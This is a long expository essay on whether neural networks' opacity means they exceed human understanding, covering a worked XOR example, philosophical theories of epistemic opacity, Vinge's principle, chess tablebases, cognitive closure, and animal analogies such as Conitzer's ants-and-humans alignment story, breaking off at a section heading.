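# Opacity in neural networks: whether they may exceed human understanding, and what their outputs can show

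## What is opaque about a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It turns one list of numbers, representing a photograph, a sentence or a set of measurements, into another, representing a label, a forecast or the next word of a text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks, and so are many of the programs that analyse medical scans or predict the shapes of proteins. Engineers design a network's general structure, and an automatic procedure sets the adjustable numbers. As a result, people can build a network that works and see every number in it without being able to explain how it arrives at its answers.

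A system is opaque to a person or group when they cannot follow its workings, so opacity depends on who is looking and what they want to know. A black box is a system that people judge only by its inputs and outputs, because they either cannot access its workings or cannot understand them. Some people draw large conclusions from opacity, for example that networks may reason in ways humans cannot follow, and that an output that looks foolish may not be. Assessing these conclusions requires knowing exactly what people do not understand about a network. They do completely understand its arithmetic.

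### A network small enough to read

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

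Here is a complete network with two inputs, x and y, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x + y)

h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

If each input is either 0 or 1, there are four cases.

| x | y | x + y | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weights are the numbers in the formulas: the four 1s that multiply x and y, the −1 in the second line, and the 1 and −2 in the third. (This loose use of "weights" includes biases, so there are nine in all, counting two biases of zero.) The weights stay the same for every input. The activations are the values of h1 and h2, which change from row to row.

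All nine numbers in this network are visible, but none is labelled "exclusive-or", the logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of two statements is true. Someone has to find that description, which requires deciding what the numbers stand for. The network computes exclusive-or if 1 means true and 0 means false, but if those meanings are swapped, the same arithmetic computes "if and only if", which is true when the two statements agree. A description can also fit the whole table and still be wrong about the network. "The output is the distance between x and y" matches all four rows, but when x and y are both 0.5, the network gives 1, while the distance is 0. The output actually depends on the sum x + y, rising until the sum reaches 1 and then falling to 0 when the sum is 2.

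*The XOR Problem*, a university course text, presents exclusive-or as the simplest true-or-false function that a network without a hidden layer cannot compute. Suppose a single neuron computes it by firing exactly when ax + by + c > 0. It must not fire on (0, 0), so c ≤ 0. It must fire on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a + c > 0 and b + c > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives a + b + 2c > 0, so a + b + c > −c ≥ 0. The neuron therefore also fires on (1, 1), where exclusive-or is false.

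### How training sets the weights

People can choose nine numbers without a procedure, but finding the weights of a large network requires one, called training. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the standard case in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Researchers collect examples with known answers and choose a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs fall from those answers. An algorithm starts from some initial weights and repeatedly changes them to reduce the loss. The researchers then test the network on examples they kept out of training. For a language model, the known answer is mostly the next piece of text.

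The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives a simple rule for each change, which is to move every weight in proportion to −∂error/∂w, that is, in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose every weight in the little network has reached its final value except the −2, which is still at −1.5. On the input (1, 1) the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The right answer is 0, so the squared error is 0.25. The slope of the error with respect to this weight is 2 × 0.5 × h2 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −1.6, the output drops to 0.4 and the error to 0.16. Real training applies the same rule to all the weights at once, over a vast number of examples.

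That rule contains no reference to exclusive-or and no statement of what h2 is for. The procedure favors any arrangement of weights that lowers the error. This is why the designers of a trained network can be like a stranger who finds the three formulas above without the explanation, except that the designers face billions of numbers.

### Being kept out and being lost inside

A system can be a black box because people lack access to its workings or because they don't understand them, and these problems need different remedies. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases like that of a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided" against a credit card, although the bank could find out the reasons. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. American courts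 use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, but its documentation suggests that it is not especially complicated, so disclosing how it works would solve the problem. A chatbot behind a website is a black box to its customers in the same way, regardless of how well its makers understand it.

Disclosure explains much less about a large neural network. When a company publishes its model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can read every weight and record every activation, but still lack a description like "exclusive-or" that explains them. Müller uses "standard opacity" for cases where even the experts do not know what the system does, and "deep opacity" for cases where they could not possibly know.

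The best-known classification is older and comes from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), a study of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. It traces opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the character of machine-learning algorithms together with the scale at which they run. Laws can address secrecy, and education can address illiteracy. Scale is an obstacle even for trained and well-informed people. As Wood and Rebera point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a person may be competent to understand each part of a model but have no hope of getting through them all. Developers may also replace a model within months or weeks, before anyone could finish reviewing it.

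### Steps that nobody can survey

The philosophical term "epistemic opacity" comes from Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), who worked on computer simulation. Schliesser (2026) writes in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* that Humphreys saw about thirty years ago that early neural networks raised a question physicists had already faced with Monte Carlo simulations, which rely on repeated random sampling. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice.

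In Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, quotes the stronger version: a process is *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The philosopher Florian Boge, with Paul Grünke, added a further level, *fundamental* opacity, where no one at all can know them. (Someone who could never grasp a certain truth, however long they tried, is in the condition that philosophers call cognitive closure.)

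The significance of essential opacity depends on which elements count as relevant. If every step of the arithmetic counts, the condition is easy to meet. A language model performs very roughly one multiplication per weight for each piece of text it processes. For a model with one billion weights, a person doing one multiplication a second without sleep would need nearly 32 years to work through a single piece. But the same is true of any billion-step calculation, including those whose purpose and method everybody understands, so a person can know what the steps accomplish without being able to follow them all.

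A further difficulty is that people may not know which features of a neural network account for its successes and failures, even if they work through all of its arithmetic. Doboszewski and Elder illustrate this with a remark by the philosopher Eric Winsberg about climate models, whose builders and users do not always know why the models succeed or fail.

Wood and Rebera go further, holding that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice. They count a system as opaque in principle where people do not yet know the mathematics behind it, and where no person oversaw the setting of its weights. Their reasons support a weaker claim, because neither fact rules out somebody understanding the system later.

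Schliesser observes that human minds, too, are often opaque to each other in Humphreys's sense, and that people lack access to much of what their own brains do. He treats this ignorance as largely practical, depending on whether the result is worth the effort of watching the process.

### How a network learns and what it has learned

In 2022, Boge drew another distinction, between opacity about *how* a network learns and opacity about *what* it learns. A network can have the second kind without the first. A person wrote the little network's weights by hand, so there is no training to understand, but a stranger would still have to discover that it computes exclusive-or. Similarly, an engineer might log every weight adjustment during training and still not know what the finished network picks out in its data.

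Stein and Raidl stress that designers struggle to explain what happens during learning even when they can watch the entire process. They attribute this to three features that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather: the outcome can depend heavily on the initial weights, each update feeds into the next, and the course of training depends on the particular data. They argue that removing these features would change how such systems learn, so some opacity about learning may be irreducible. This argument concerns how the weights change during training, and it leaves open how much people can find out about the final weights.

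Opacity about what a network has learned bears more directly on whether it thinks along human lines. Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. A specialist who helps to design a program for analysing brain scans may choose measurements that mean something in her field, such as the thickness of the cortex. A deep network can instead construct its own intermediate quantities from the raw image, and these may not match any measurement a psychiatrist would recognise. Humphreys holds that the computer builds the details of its internal representations itself, and that people may be unable to interpret some of the patterns it finds. Ratti thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about science, because researchers keep control of other parts of the work, but he accepts that the representations are often hard to read. Tools for reading them exist, and interpretability is research that explains a network's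 behaviour by what its weights and activations represent and do. Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, argues that many methods presented as explanations leave the learned structure largely unexplained.

### Where the debate stands

In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beisbart (2026) writes that the successes of AI in producing knowledge are "not (yet) fully understood". He says computer scientists struggle to explain why a given input leads to a certain output and why some models do so well on data they were not trained on. The field has not settled whether this gap in understanding is temporary.

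Philosophers have made more progress on whether people may rely on a system that nobody can explain. Beisbart's main example is AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, a high fraction of them very accurately. He thinks it seems fair to believe its next prediction, given this record. Doboszewski and Elder reach a similar conclusion about images of black holes, provided that other methods supply independent checks. Whether an opaque model can also give people *understanding* of its subject is more contested. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out the worry that a model helps people understand something only if they understand the model, a condition that the philosopher Emily Sullivan rejects. Boge quotes a staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding project, who said in 2020 that AlphaFold had improved protein structure prediction without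 directly increasing anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

*On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) holds that neither users nor engineers can follow, in real time, the steps by which a language model produces an output, and that it is "by no means obvious" they could always do so afterwards. It adds that the running model also lacks clear access to its own workings, which matters for anything it writes about its own reasoning.

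### The argument from opacity

One argument about intelligence and ability starts from this opacity. Its first premise is a claim about what people can currently explain, and its conclusions depend on that premise.

1. Nobody can fully explain the computation. No person, the developers included, can give a complete account of how a large neural network gets from a particular input to its output.
2. So the network may use methods or concepts that people lack. Training selects weights for low error, and a method can lower the error whether or not any human being has ever thought of it.
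3. Outputs produced in this way can look wrong and be right. People judge an answer by the methods they know, and a correct answer from an unfamiliar method may strike them as a blunder, much as human conduct may look senseless to an animal.
4. So looking wrong does not show a lack of intelligence. The fault may lie with the observer, who cannot see what makes the output a good one.
5. So outputs alone do not settle what the system can do. Its capability, meaning what it could do under the best conditions anyone could give it, may differ from what an observer would conclude by watching it.

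## Whether what is not understood is beyond understanding

The claim that a large neural network may exceed human understanding goes further than the claim that nobody understands it now. It also covers every future attempt to understand the network, and it usually suggests that the network is in some way cleverer than people. In the argument from opacity, today's failure is a reason to expect a lasting one. The example of an untrained network shows why this inference is hasty.

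### A network with random weights

An image classifier with a billion randomly set weights will accept a photograph and return a label. Nobody can follow the billion multiplications in between or say what any neuron stands for, so the network meets Humphreys's definition of opacity as fully as a trained one does. With ten equally common labels, it will pick the right one about one time in ten, which is no better than guessing.

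A trained network probably contains something to understand, while the dice-rolled network does not. The evidence for this is that the trained network gets its labels right. Opacity is not evidence for it, because both networks are opaque.

Probability makes the same point. Let H be the hypothesis that a network uses a method beyond human understanding. On learning that the network is opaque, a person should multiply the odds of H by

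P(opaque | H) / P(opaque | not H).

Nearly every large network is now opaque whatever it does, so both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. Someone who gave H odds of 1 to 9 beforehand should still give it about the same odds.

Opacity stops people from ruling H out. People can check all nine numbers of the small exclusive-or network to confirm that it contains no unfamiliar method, but they can't yet do that for a model with billions of weights. So "the network may use methods that people lack" is true if "may" means "for all anyone knows", but opacity gives no reason to think this is likely.

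### Four meanings of "exceeds understanding"

The claim is also vague. A move, a design or a line of reasoning can exceed a person's understanding in at least four senses:

1. The person cannot predict it in advance.
2. The person would not recognise it as a solution until someone explained it.
3. It is correct, but it has no short explanation.
4. No human mind could ever grasp it.

Evidence that something is unpredictable is weak evidence that it cannot be explained, and even weaker evidence that humans will never be able to understand it. Much of the writing on this subject fails to keep these three claims separate.

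### Choices that nobody can predict

The novelist Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human being with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an online encyclopaedia entry on AI alignment written largely by Eliezer Yudkowsky, derives a general rule from this: nobody can predict the exact choices of an agent more skilled than themselves in a domain. The entry calls this Vinge's principle. For example, a person who could predict every move made by Deep Blue, IBM's 1990s chess program, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

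The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the principle into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. Then the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But by definition no person is. So the supposition is false.

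Being able to predict a system's decisions does not by itself make someone as intelligent as the system. A person with a copy of a superintelligent system can run it to learn what the original will decide, and then make the same decisions, without being superintelligent herself. The proof works only if "predict" means "predict unaided", and then it nearly restates the definition of "smarter".

Even then, the principle rules out only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as an inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that people can do better than chance. People can often predict results much better than actions. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would choose moves that tended to win. Arbital rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. The principle fails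 in very simple domains such as noughts and crosses, where a person who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly and no intelligence can play better.

The proof also does not depend on opacity. It would apply to a superhuman chess program whose every line the programmers had written and understood. They would know exactly how it chose its moves but could not say what it would play next without doing the calculation. The proof does not cover what people can learn afterwards either. A chess player who failed to foresee a move may understand it fully once it has been played. Yampolskiy himself says that unpredictability is related to incomprehensibility but is not the same thing.

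A system can also be unpredictable without being intelligent. The dice-rolled network is unpredictable to anyone who doesn't do its arithmetic. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives a more realistic case: a program searches a part of a problem that people find hard to handle and finds surprising strategies, though it is less competent than people overall. The entry suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour fit this pattern.

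### Solutions that nobody would recognise

In a stronger sense, a solution exceeds understanding if people could look at it and still not see that it is a solution. Arbital calls an agent strongly cognitively uncontainable when it knows facts that people lack and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. In its example, an eleventh-century reader who wants to cool a house would understand running cold river water over a surface, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. The reader would not know that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates and gives that heat up again when a compressor squeezes the vapour, which lets a pump move heat from a warm room to hotter air outside.

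A solution can exceed what people understand in this way, and the same could be true of a neural network's solution. But the difference between the eleventh-century reader and a modern engineer is information. Both have the same kind of brain, and the reader could learn the physics, though it might take years of schooling rather than a day's tour of a factory. People can also often confirm that a solution works long before they know why, as the reader could notice that the room had become cold without knowing any physics.

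Researchers disagree about how far such solutions could depart from anything familiar. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence would be subject to the same laws of nature as people and would be unlikely to overturn the ones already known, so inventions that exploit those laws may look familiar. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, also question the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. In some fields, human needs also limit how unfamiliar a good solution can be. A city is badly planned if its residents cannot find their way around it, so any planner, however intelligent, has a reason to keep the layout easy to understand.

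Still, the air conditioner works entirely by known physics, and the sketch would baffle its reader anyway. A solution that somebody could eventually explain may also be explained too late to help in a crisis. A sixteenth-century general might understand modern weapons after long study, but he would have lost the war by then.

### Correct moves with no short explanation

Some answers remain baffling even though people know every relevant fact. The clearest examples come from chess endgame tables, also called tablebases. Each table gives the result under perfect play for every legal position with a given set of pieces, usually with the number of moves it takes.

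ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how Ken Thompson built such a table in the early 1980s for king and queen against king and rook. His program marked every checkmate with a zero. It then worked backwards, putting a one on each position from which a player could give mate at once and a two on each position where every legal reply led to a marked position. It continued until it had dealt with all 1.9 million positions, which took a mainframe half a day. The longest win took 31 moves.

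Adding pieces makes the longest wins much longer. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), the longest forced mate takes 115 moves with five pieces, 262 with six and 549 with seven. The seven-piece figure is slightly inflated because the hard part begins only after six moves, when White promotes a pawn to a knight. Many specialists therefore count only as far as the next winning capture or promotion, or mate if that comes first. By that count, the seven-piece record was 517 moves, and the longest eight-piece win the physicist Marc Bourzutschky had found by May 2022 was 584, though longer ones may exist. Lichess' *Op1*, which introduces a partial eight-piece table of 63 tebibytes, says the table covers about 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions and that full tables are "not on the horizon".

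Strong players learn little from these wins. In *How God plays chess*, Frederic Friedel describes visiting Garry Kasparov and four leading analysts at a training camp. He showed them two positions from the middle of a 200-move win. White needed eight accurate moves to get from one to the other, and any slip would have allowed a draw. Friedel asked only which position came first. After a few minutes the whole team laughed and said it was impossible to tell, because the two looked equivalent. ChessBase also shows a six-piece position in which one quiet rook move forces mate in 254 moves and every other move allows a draw.

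A program playing from a table looks up a stored result instead of reasoning about the position, so its moves do not come from a superior mind. If the moves are beyond human understanding, it is in the same way that the billionth digit of pi is, which may have no explanation beyond the calculation that produces it. A far more intelligent being might be able to explain the digit no better than people can.

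In one respect, people understand the tables completely. They can describe Thompson's method in a paragraph and use it to explain why the rook move is right: the program has worked through the alternatives, and they do not win. But they lack an explanation in terms of plans and threats that a player could apply to the next position without a computer.

Nobody has proved that no such explanation exists, and players have found some where others saw only confusion. Grandmasters used to say that queen against rook was easy to win, then failed repeatedly against Thompson's table. Peter Leko, at fourteen, failed too, then worked out the strategy in his head overnight and played it flawlessly at breakfast. *A Database as a Second* recounts how the Dutch grandmaster Jan Timman prepared for an ending with two bishops against a knight by studying published computer analysis, and beat Jonathan Speelman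 with it at Linares in 1992. Both endings are shorter than the record wins, and players may never come to understand the long ones through such study, but a failure by five experts over a few minutes can't establish that.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of advanced AI systems must lack a good explanation. He asks for an explanation that is simpler than the full model but keeps all the information relevant to the decision. This makes explaining a form of lossless compression, like shrinking a computer file so that the original can be restored exactly. Some files cannot be shrunk this way, because there are more binary strings of any given length than there are shorter ones. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (four with two digits, two with one digit,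 and the empty string), so at least one of the eight has no shorter code of its own.

The counting argument correctly shows that some strings are incompressible, but it does not show that any particular decision by a trained network is among them. Training succeeds by exploiting regularities in data, and those same regularities make compression possible. Weights chosen by rolling dice are almost certainly incompressible, yet a network with those weights does no better than guessing, so incompressibility is a poor sign of depth.

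Yampolskiy's argument also depends heavily on requiring explanations to be completely accurate. His example is a program that approves mortgages on the basis of a hundred facts about each applicant. If it explains a refusal by naming the two most important facts, the explanation counts as inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. By that standard, it is also inaccurate to say that a window broke because a ball hit it, since this leaves out the individual molecules. A useful explanation leaves out what makes little difference. A bank could test whether the other 98 facts make little difference by changing them and seeing whether the decision changes.

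His argument about length is stronger. He suggests that an ideal explanation of a decision would be a proof that it was correct, as when a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing that mate follows in twelve moves. But proofs can be too long for anyone to take in. He adds that an engineer could in principle rewrite any network as a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read and still not understand. The long endgame wins are examples of this, and large networks may contain others.

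It is harder to say how common they are outside chess. Thompson could build his table because a computer can check every position. Computers cannot do the same for all possible drugs, scientific theories or business plans, so a system that does well in those fields must rely on some pattern that lets it skip most of the search. People might be able to explain such a pattern, but it may also be one they cannot put into words, or one that involves thousands of small effects and no large ones.

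### Truths closed to human minds

In its strongest sense, "exceeds understanding" means what the philosopher Colin McGinn called cognitive closure in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). A kind of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. The theory may still be true, and may even be simple for some other kind of mind.

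McGinn's example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, and asks how people could ever discover what that property is. Through introspection, they can observe their experiences but not the brain. Through perception, even with the best instruments, they can observe the brain only as a physical object in space, and never observe experience in it. Scientists can also infer what they do not observe, but McGinn thinks that inferences from observations of the brain will only ever lead to more physical properties. If all three methods fail, people cannot discover the property.

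Critics can dispute the part of McGinn's argument about inference, since physicists have arrived at curved spacetime and quantum fields, which resemble nothing that anybody perceives. Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his reasoning depends on peculiarities of that subject and does not carry over to a network that recognises faces or translates Finnish. A more modest argument does carry over. Human brains, like those of apes, evolved for purposes other than discovering every truth, so it would be remarkable if they had no limits.

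The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He draws on the well-established fact that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. If a superior being understood a theory because of its greater speed or memory, people could make up the difference with notebooks, computers and patience. Deutsch denies that the being could have any other kind of advantage, because a brain that can carry out any computation can carry out whatever happens in the being's head.

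Pencil and paper greatly extend what people can understand. Nobody can hold a hundred-page proof in mind at once, but mathematicians can check it line by line and name its parts, so that the reasoning in one chapter becomes a single step in the next. This works only where the parts have usable summaries, which the long endgame wins seem to lack.

Time is a harder limit. Doing the billion multiplications behind one piece of text by hand would take nearly 32 years, so an answer of a hundred pieces would take about 3,200 years. A large group could share the work, but each member would have only a fragment of it, and it is unclear whether the group would then understand the answer.

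A deeper problem with the appeal to computers is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Deutsch can agree, since he takes understanding to mean creating and criticising explanations, but then the universality of the brain as hardware is not enough for his conclusion. A laptop is a general-purpose computer, but one that runs only a chess program will never learn French. Deutsch's conclusion depends on whether the "program" of the human mind can acquire every concept, and the theory of computation does not settle that. Something can also be universal in one respect and limited in another. For example, ordinary numerals can express every whole number, but they cannot express one half without a further invention.

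Differences between people cause trouble for both sides. If every human being is a universal explainer, then anyone could master quantum mechanics with enough time and teaching. If only some are, a sharp boundary divides humanity, and nobody has said where it lies. If the ability comes in degrees, there is no obvious reason why it couldn't exist in higher degrees than any human has reached. A defender of Deutsch can reply that people differ in speed, interest and schooling but not in what they could eventually understand. Researchers could partly test this by paying to educate adults who had never learned to read up to university level, though a failure might only mean that one lifetime was too short.

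Yampolskiy predicts a barrier to human understanding for any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score mainly ranks a person against other people. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, and under a normal distribution we would expect none of eight billion people to reach it. The score shows how rare such a person would be, but not which concepts only they could understand.

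He also argues that because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and other minds could have many more, there must be minds that no human mind can fully understand. This holds if full understanding means having a separate mental state for every state of the other mind, but people rarely need that. For example, everyone knows that a counter with a trillion digits will add one next, although nobody could remember the number it shows.

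The available evidence does not settle whether McGinn or Deutsch is right, because closure and ordinary ignorance look the same to people. If a network's method were permanently closed to them, they would see a working system that nobody had managed to explain, which is also what they see when nobody has explained it yet. Researchers have since explained parts of several networks that were once opaque. Each such success removes one candidate for closure, but no number of failures can prove that a network's method is beyond human understanding.

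### Thought that nobody could interpret

Donald Davidson raised a different doubt, about whether people could ever have grounds for attributing wholly incomprehensible thought to anything. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he considers a language that cannot be translated into ours at all. He argues that to treat a series of noises as speech, an observer must at least partly work out what the speaker means and believes. That requires finding the speaker mostly right, by the observer's own standards, about things such as whether it is raining. If every attempt fails, the observer has no reason to call the noises speech, and any evidence that nobody could interpret them would be evidence that they are not speech.

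If a network's outputs made no sense to people in any respect, nothing would distinguish it from a network whose weights were set by rolling dice. The outputs therefore could not support an extreme version of the argument from opacity, which holds that they make no sense because the network reasons in ways beyond human understanding.

The observer could look for order without knowing what it means. If a piece of music sounds like static to every listener but other programs can predict or compress it, it has some structure that people do not hear. Such order would give the observer something to explain, but it would be far from showing thought, since mindless things such as crystals and the tides also have structure. Failing to find order would not prove that there is none, because a well-encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key.

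Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. There would be truths about physics that they could never grasp, and one of them who guessed this would be right, even without being able to name an example. The reply works against anyone who thinks that no truth is beyond human understanding, but it is weaker against the point about evidence. Nagel can describe these people's situation because he knows the physics they lack. They would still need some reason to regard a particular string of symbols as physics rather than scribble.

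Davidson's objection is weakest where interpretation partly succeeds, as it nearly always does for actual AI systems. Kasparov's team could not put two positions in order, but they knew the rules, the aim of the game and that White was winning. That was enough to understand the moves as good chess, even though nobody could work out the plan behind them, if there was one. Knowing the aim is not always necessary. In an Arbital example, people come upon a huge alien machine. They might recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity and conclude that something very intelligent had designed it, without knowing what it was for.

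Davidson also discussed cases in which we understand a speaker only partially. When a speaker whom we mostly understand says something baffling, we can suppose either that she has a concept we lack or that she shares our concepts and holds a strange belief. Davidson held that no general principle forces the choice. With a machine, a third possibility is that it has made a mistake. Someone who follows 99 of a program's moves in a game but is baffled by the hundredth cannot tell from that move alone whether it reflects an unfamiliar idea or a blunder, and needs other evidence, such as who wins.

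## The comparison with animals that watch humans

People who suspect that a baffling output has an unfamiliar idea behind it often compare themselves to an animal watching a human. A dog watching its owner fill in a tax return sees the owner sit for three hours, moving only one hand. The dog could not find any point in this, although it may be the owner's most demanding task that month.

Set out as an argument, the comparison has two premises and a conclusion:

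1. Much human conduct is intelligent, although an animal watching it could not find its point.
2. An artificial system could stand to people, in understanding, as people stand to that animal.
3. So such a system's conduct could be intelligent although people could not find its point.

The first premise is plainly true, and anyone who accepts the second should accept the conclusion. But the second premise assumes a gap above human understanding as wide as the one between people and dogs. The comparison helps readers imagine that gap but gives no reason to think it exists.

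A person judging a network also differs from a dog watching someone fill in a tax return, because the dog has no view on whether the return is correct. A person who calls a network's answer wrong is usually applying a standard, such as that the items on a bill should add up to the total, and that standard may be a good one.

### From rabbits to goldfish

Vernor Vinge, the novelist after whom Vinge's principle is named, did much to spread the comparison. His list of essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 column in *Omni* as his first published piece on the "singularity", his name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the upheaval he expected to follow.

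Ten years later, Vinge (1993) used animals to make several points in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would open a gap like the one between people and "the lower animals". He also wrote that a machine far more intelligent than any person would not be a human tool, just as people are not the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

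His remarks about dogs bear more directly on understanding. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He used the example to separate "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in more than speed. Nobody can run the experiment, but few people would expect the dog to succeed. McGinn and Deutsch disagree about whether humans are in the dog's position or are already thinkers who need only time and notebooks.

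In interviews, Vinge came closer to saying that human conduct looks senseless to animals. In a 2008 conversation with Orban (in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*), he said that a goldfish could not understand the interview he was giving. Elsewhere he said that a time traveler could explain the twenty-first century to Mark Twain in a day or two, but could never explain it to a goldfish. He thought that ordinary progress leaves people in Twain's position, and that superhuman intelligence would leave them in the goldfish's.

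In a 1995 Wired interview, *Singular Visionary*, Vinge called the world beyond that point "completely unknowable". Critics were quoting the phrase in 1998, some of them in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. For that discussion, the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 responded. Several objected to "unknowable". Hanson argued that any creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, and Vinge admitted in his reply that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but he called a milder version very credible, namely that progress made by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress.

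In the email debate that followed, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the computer scientist Hal Finney asked what it would mean for an insect to understand a human. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, so their failure to understand people tells us little. But their instincts contain a rough model of the world, and that model often works on humans. A butterfly avoids people as it avoids any large animal, which helps it escape the ones who would try to catch it. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have thrived among humans without understanding any human plans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some of what far superior minds would do, at whatever level of detail human concepts allow.

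Finney's examples are all insects whose instincts work. Dodos, by contrast, did not instinctively fear sailors, and they died out within about a century of the Dutch landing on Mauritius. A cockroach's instincts also come from selection over millions of generations, and people facing a new kind of machine would have no such inherited instincts to rely on.

### Ants that employ humans

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives the most detailed version of the comparison in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, by the ants' own standards, and tells the story through short memoirs by the humans.

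In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear any anteater that comes near. Then the ants start dying in large numbers. The humans carry on with their tasks, because nobody has ever studied disease. The ants had no concept of disease, so they could not have asked the humans to study it.

In the second memoir, the humans are free to act as they like, and they feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. They therefore breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land. Workers drop each animal beside an ant colony to spear it at once, but sometimes it eats many ants first. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, where the reader immediately sees what went wrong.

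Restricting the humans to acts that the ants can recognise does not solve the problem. In a later memoir, the humans have identified a deadly fungus. The rules let them lead infected ants away from the colony but forbid an antifungal drug, because it is too far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, the humans have no such rule and try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After much controversy, a council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

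Conitzer uses ants because he thinks direct examples are impossible. His subject is options that no human could have dreamed of, and a human author can't describe an option without having thought of it. In his comparison, ants take the place of humans, so the reader can see what the ants are missing.

So the story cannot also be evidence for the gap it depicts, and Conitzer does not present it as evidence. He calls the analogy "very much broken" because ants and humans both evolved, while people make AI. He asks only what success would look like if an AI system did relate to us as we relate to ants. He also thinks many alignment researchers have something more modest in mind. One possibility he lists is a system that imitates people very well but has a shallow understanding, which shows in occasional odd mistakes. A person reading its outputs might find it hard to tell such a mistake from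 an idea too advanced for them to understand.

An ant on the farms could at most notice that an anteater arrived and that humans killed it, which is exactly what the ants want from humans. So conduct that an observer cannot understand may still look excellent to that observer. Anyone who uses the comparison to defend outputs that look wrong should, for the same reason, be less confident about outputs that look right.

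### What apes make of human action

The goldfish and the ants are imaginary observers. Psychologists have tested how well real apes understand people, and the apes did better than the comparison suggests.

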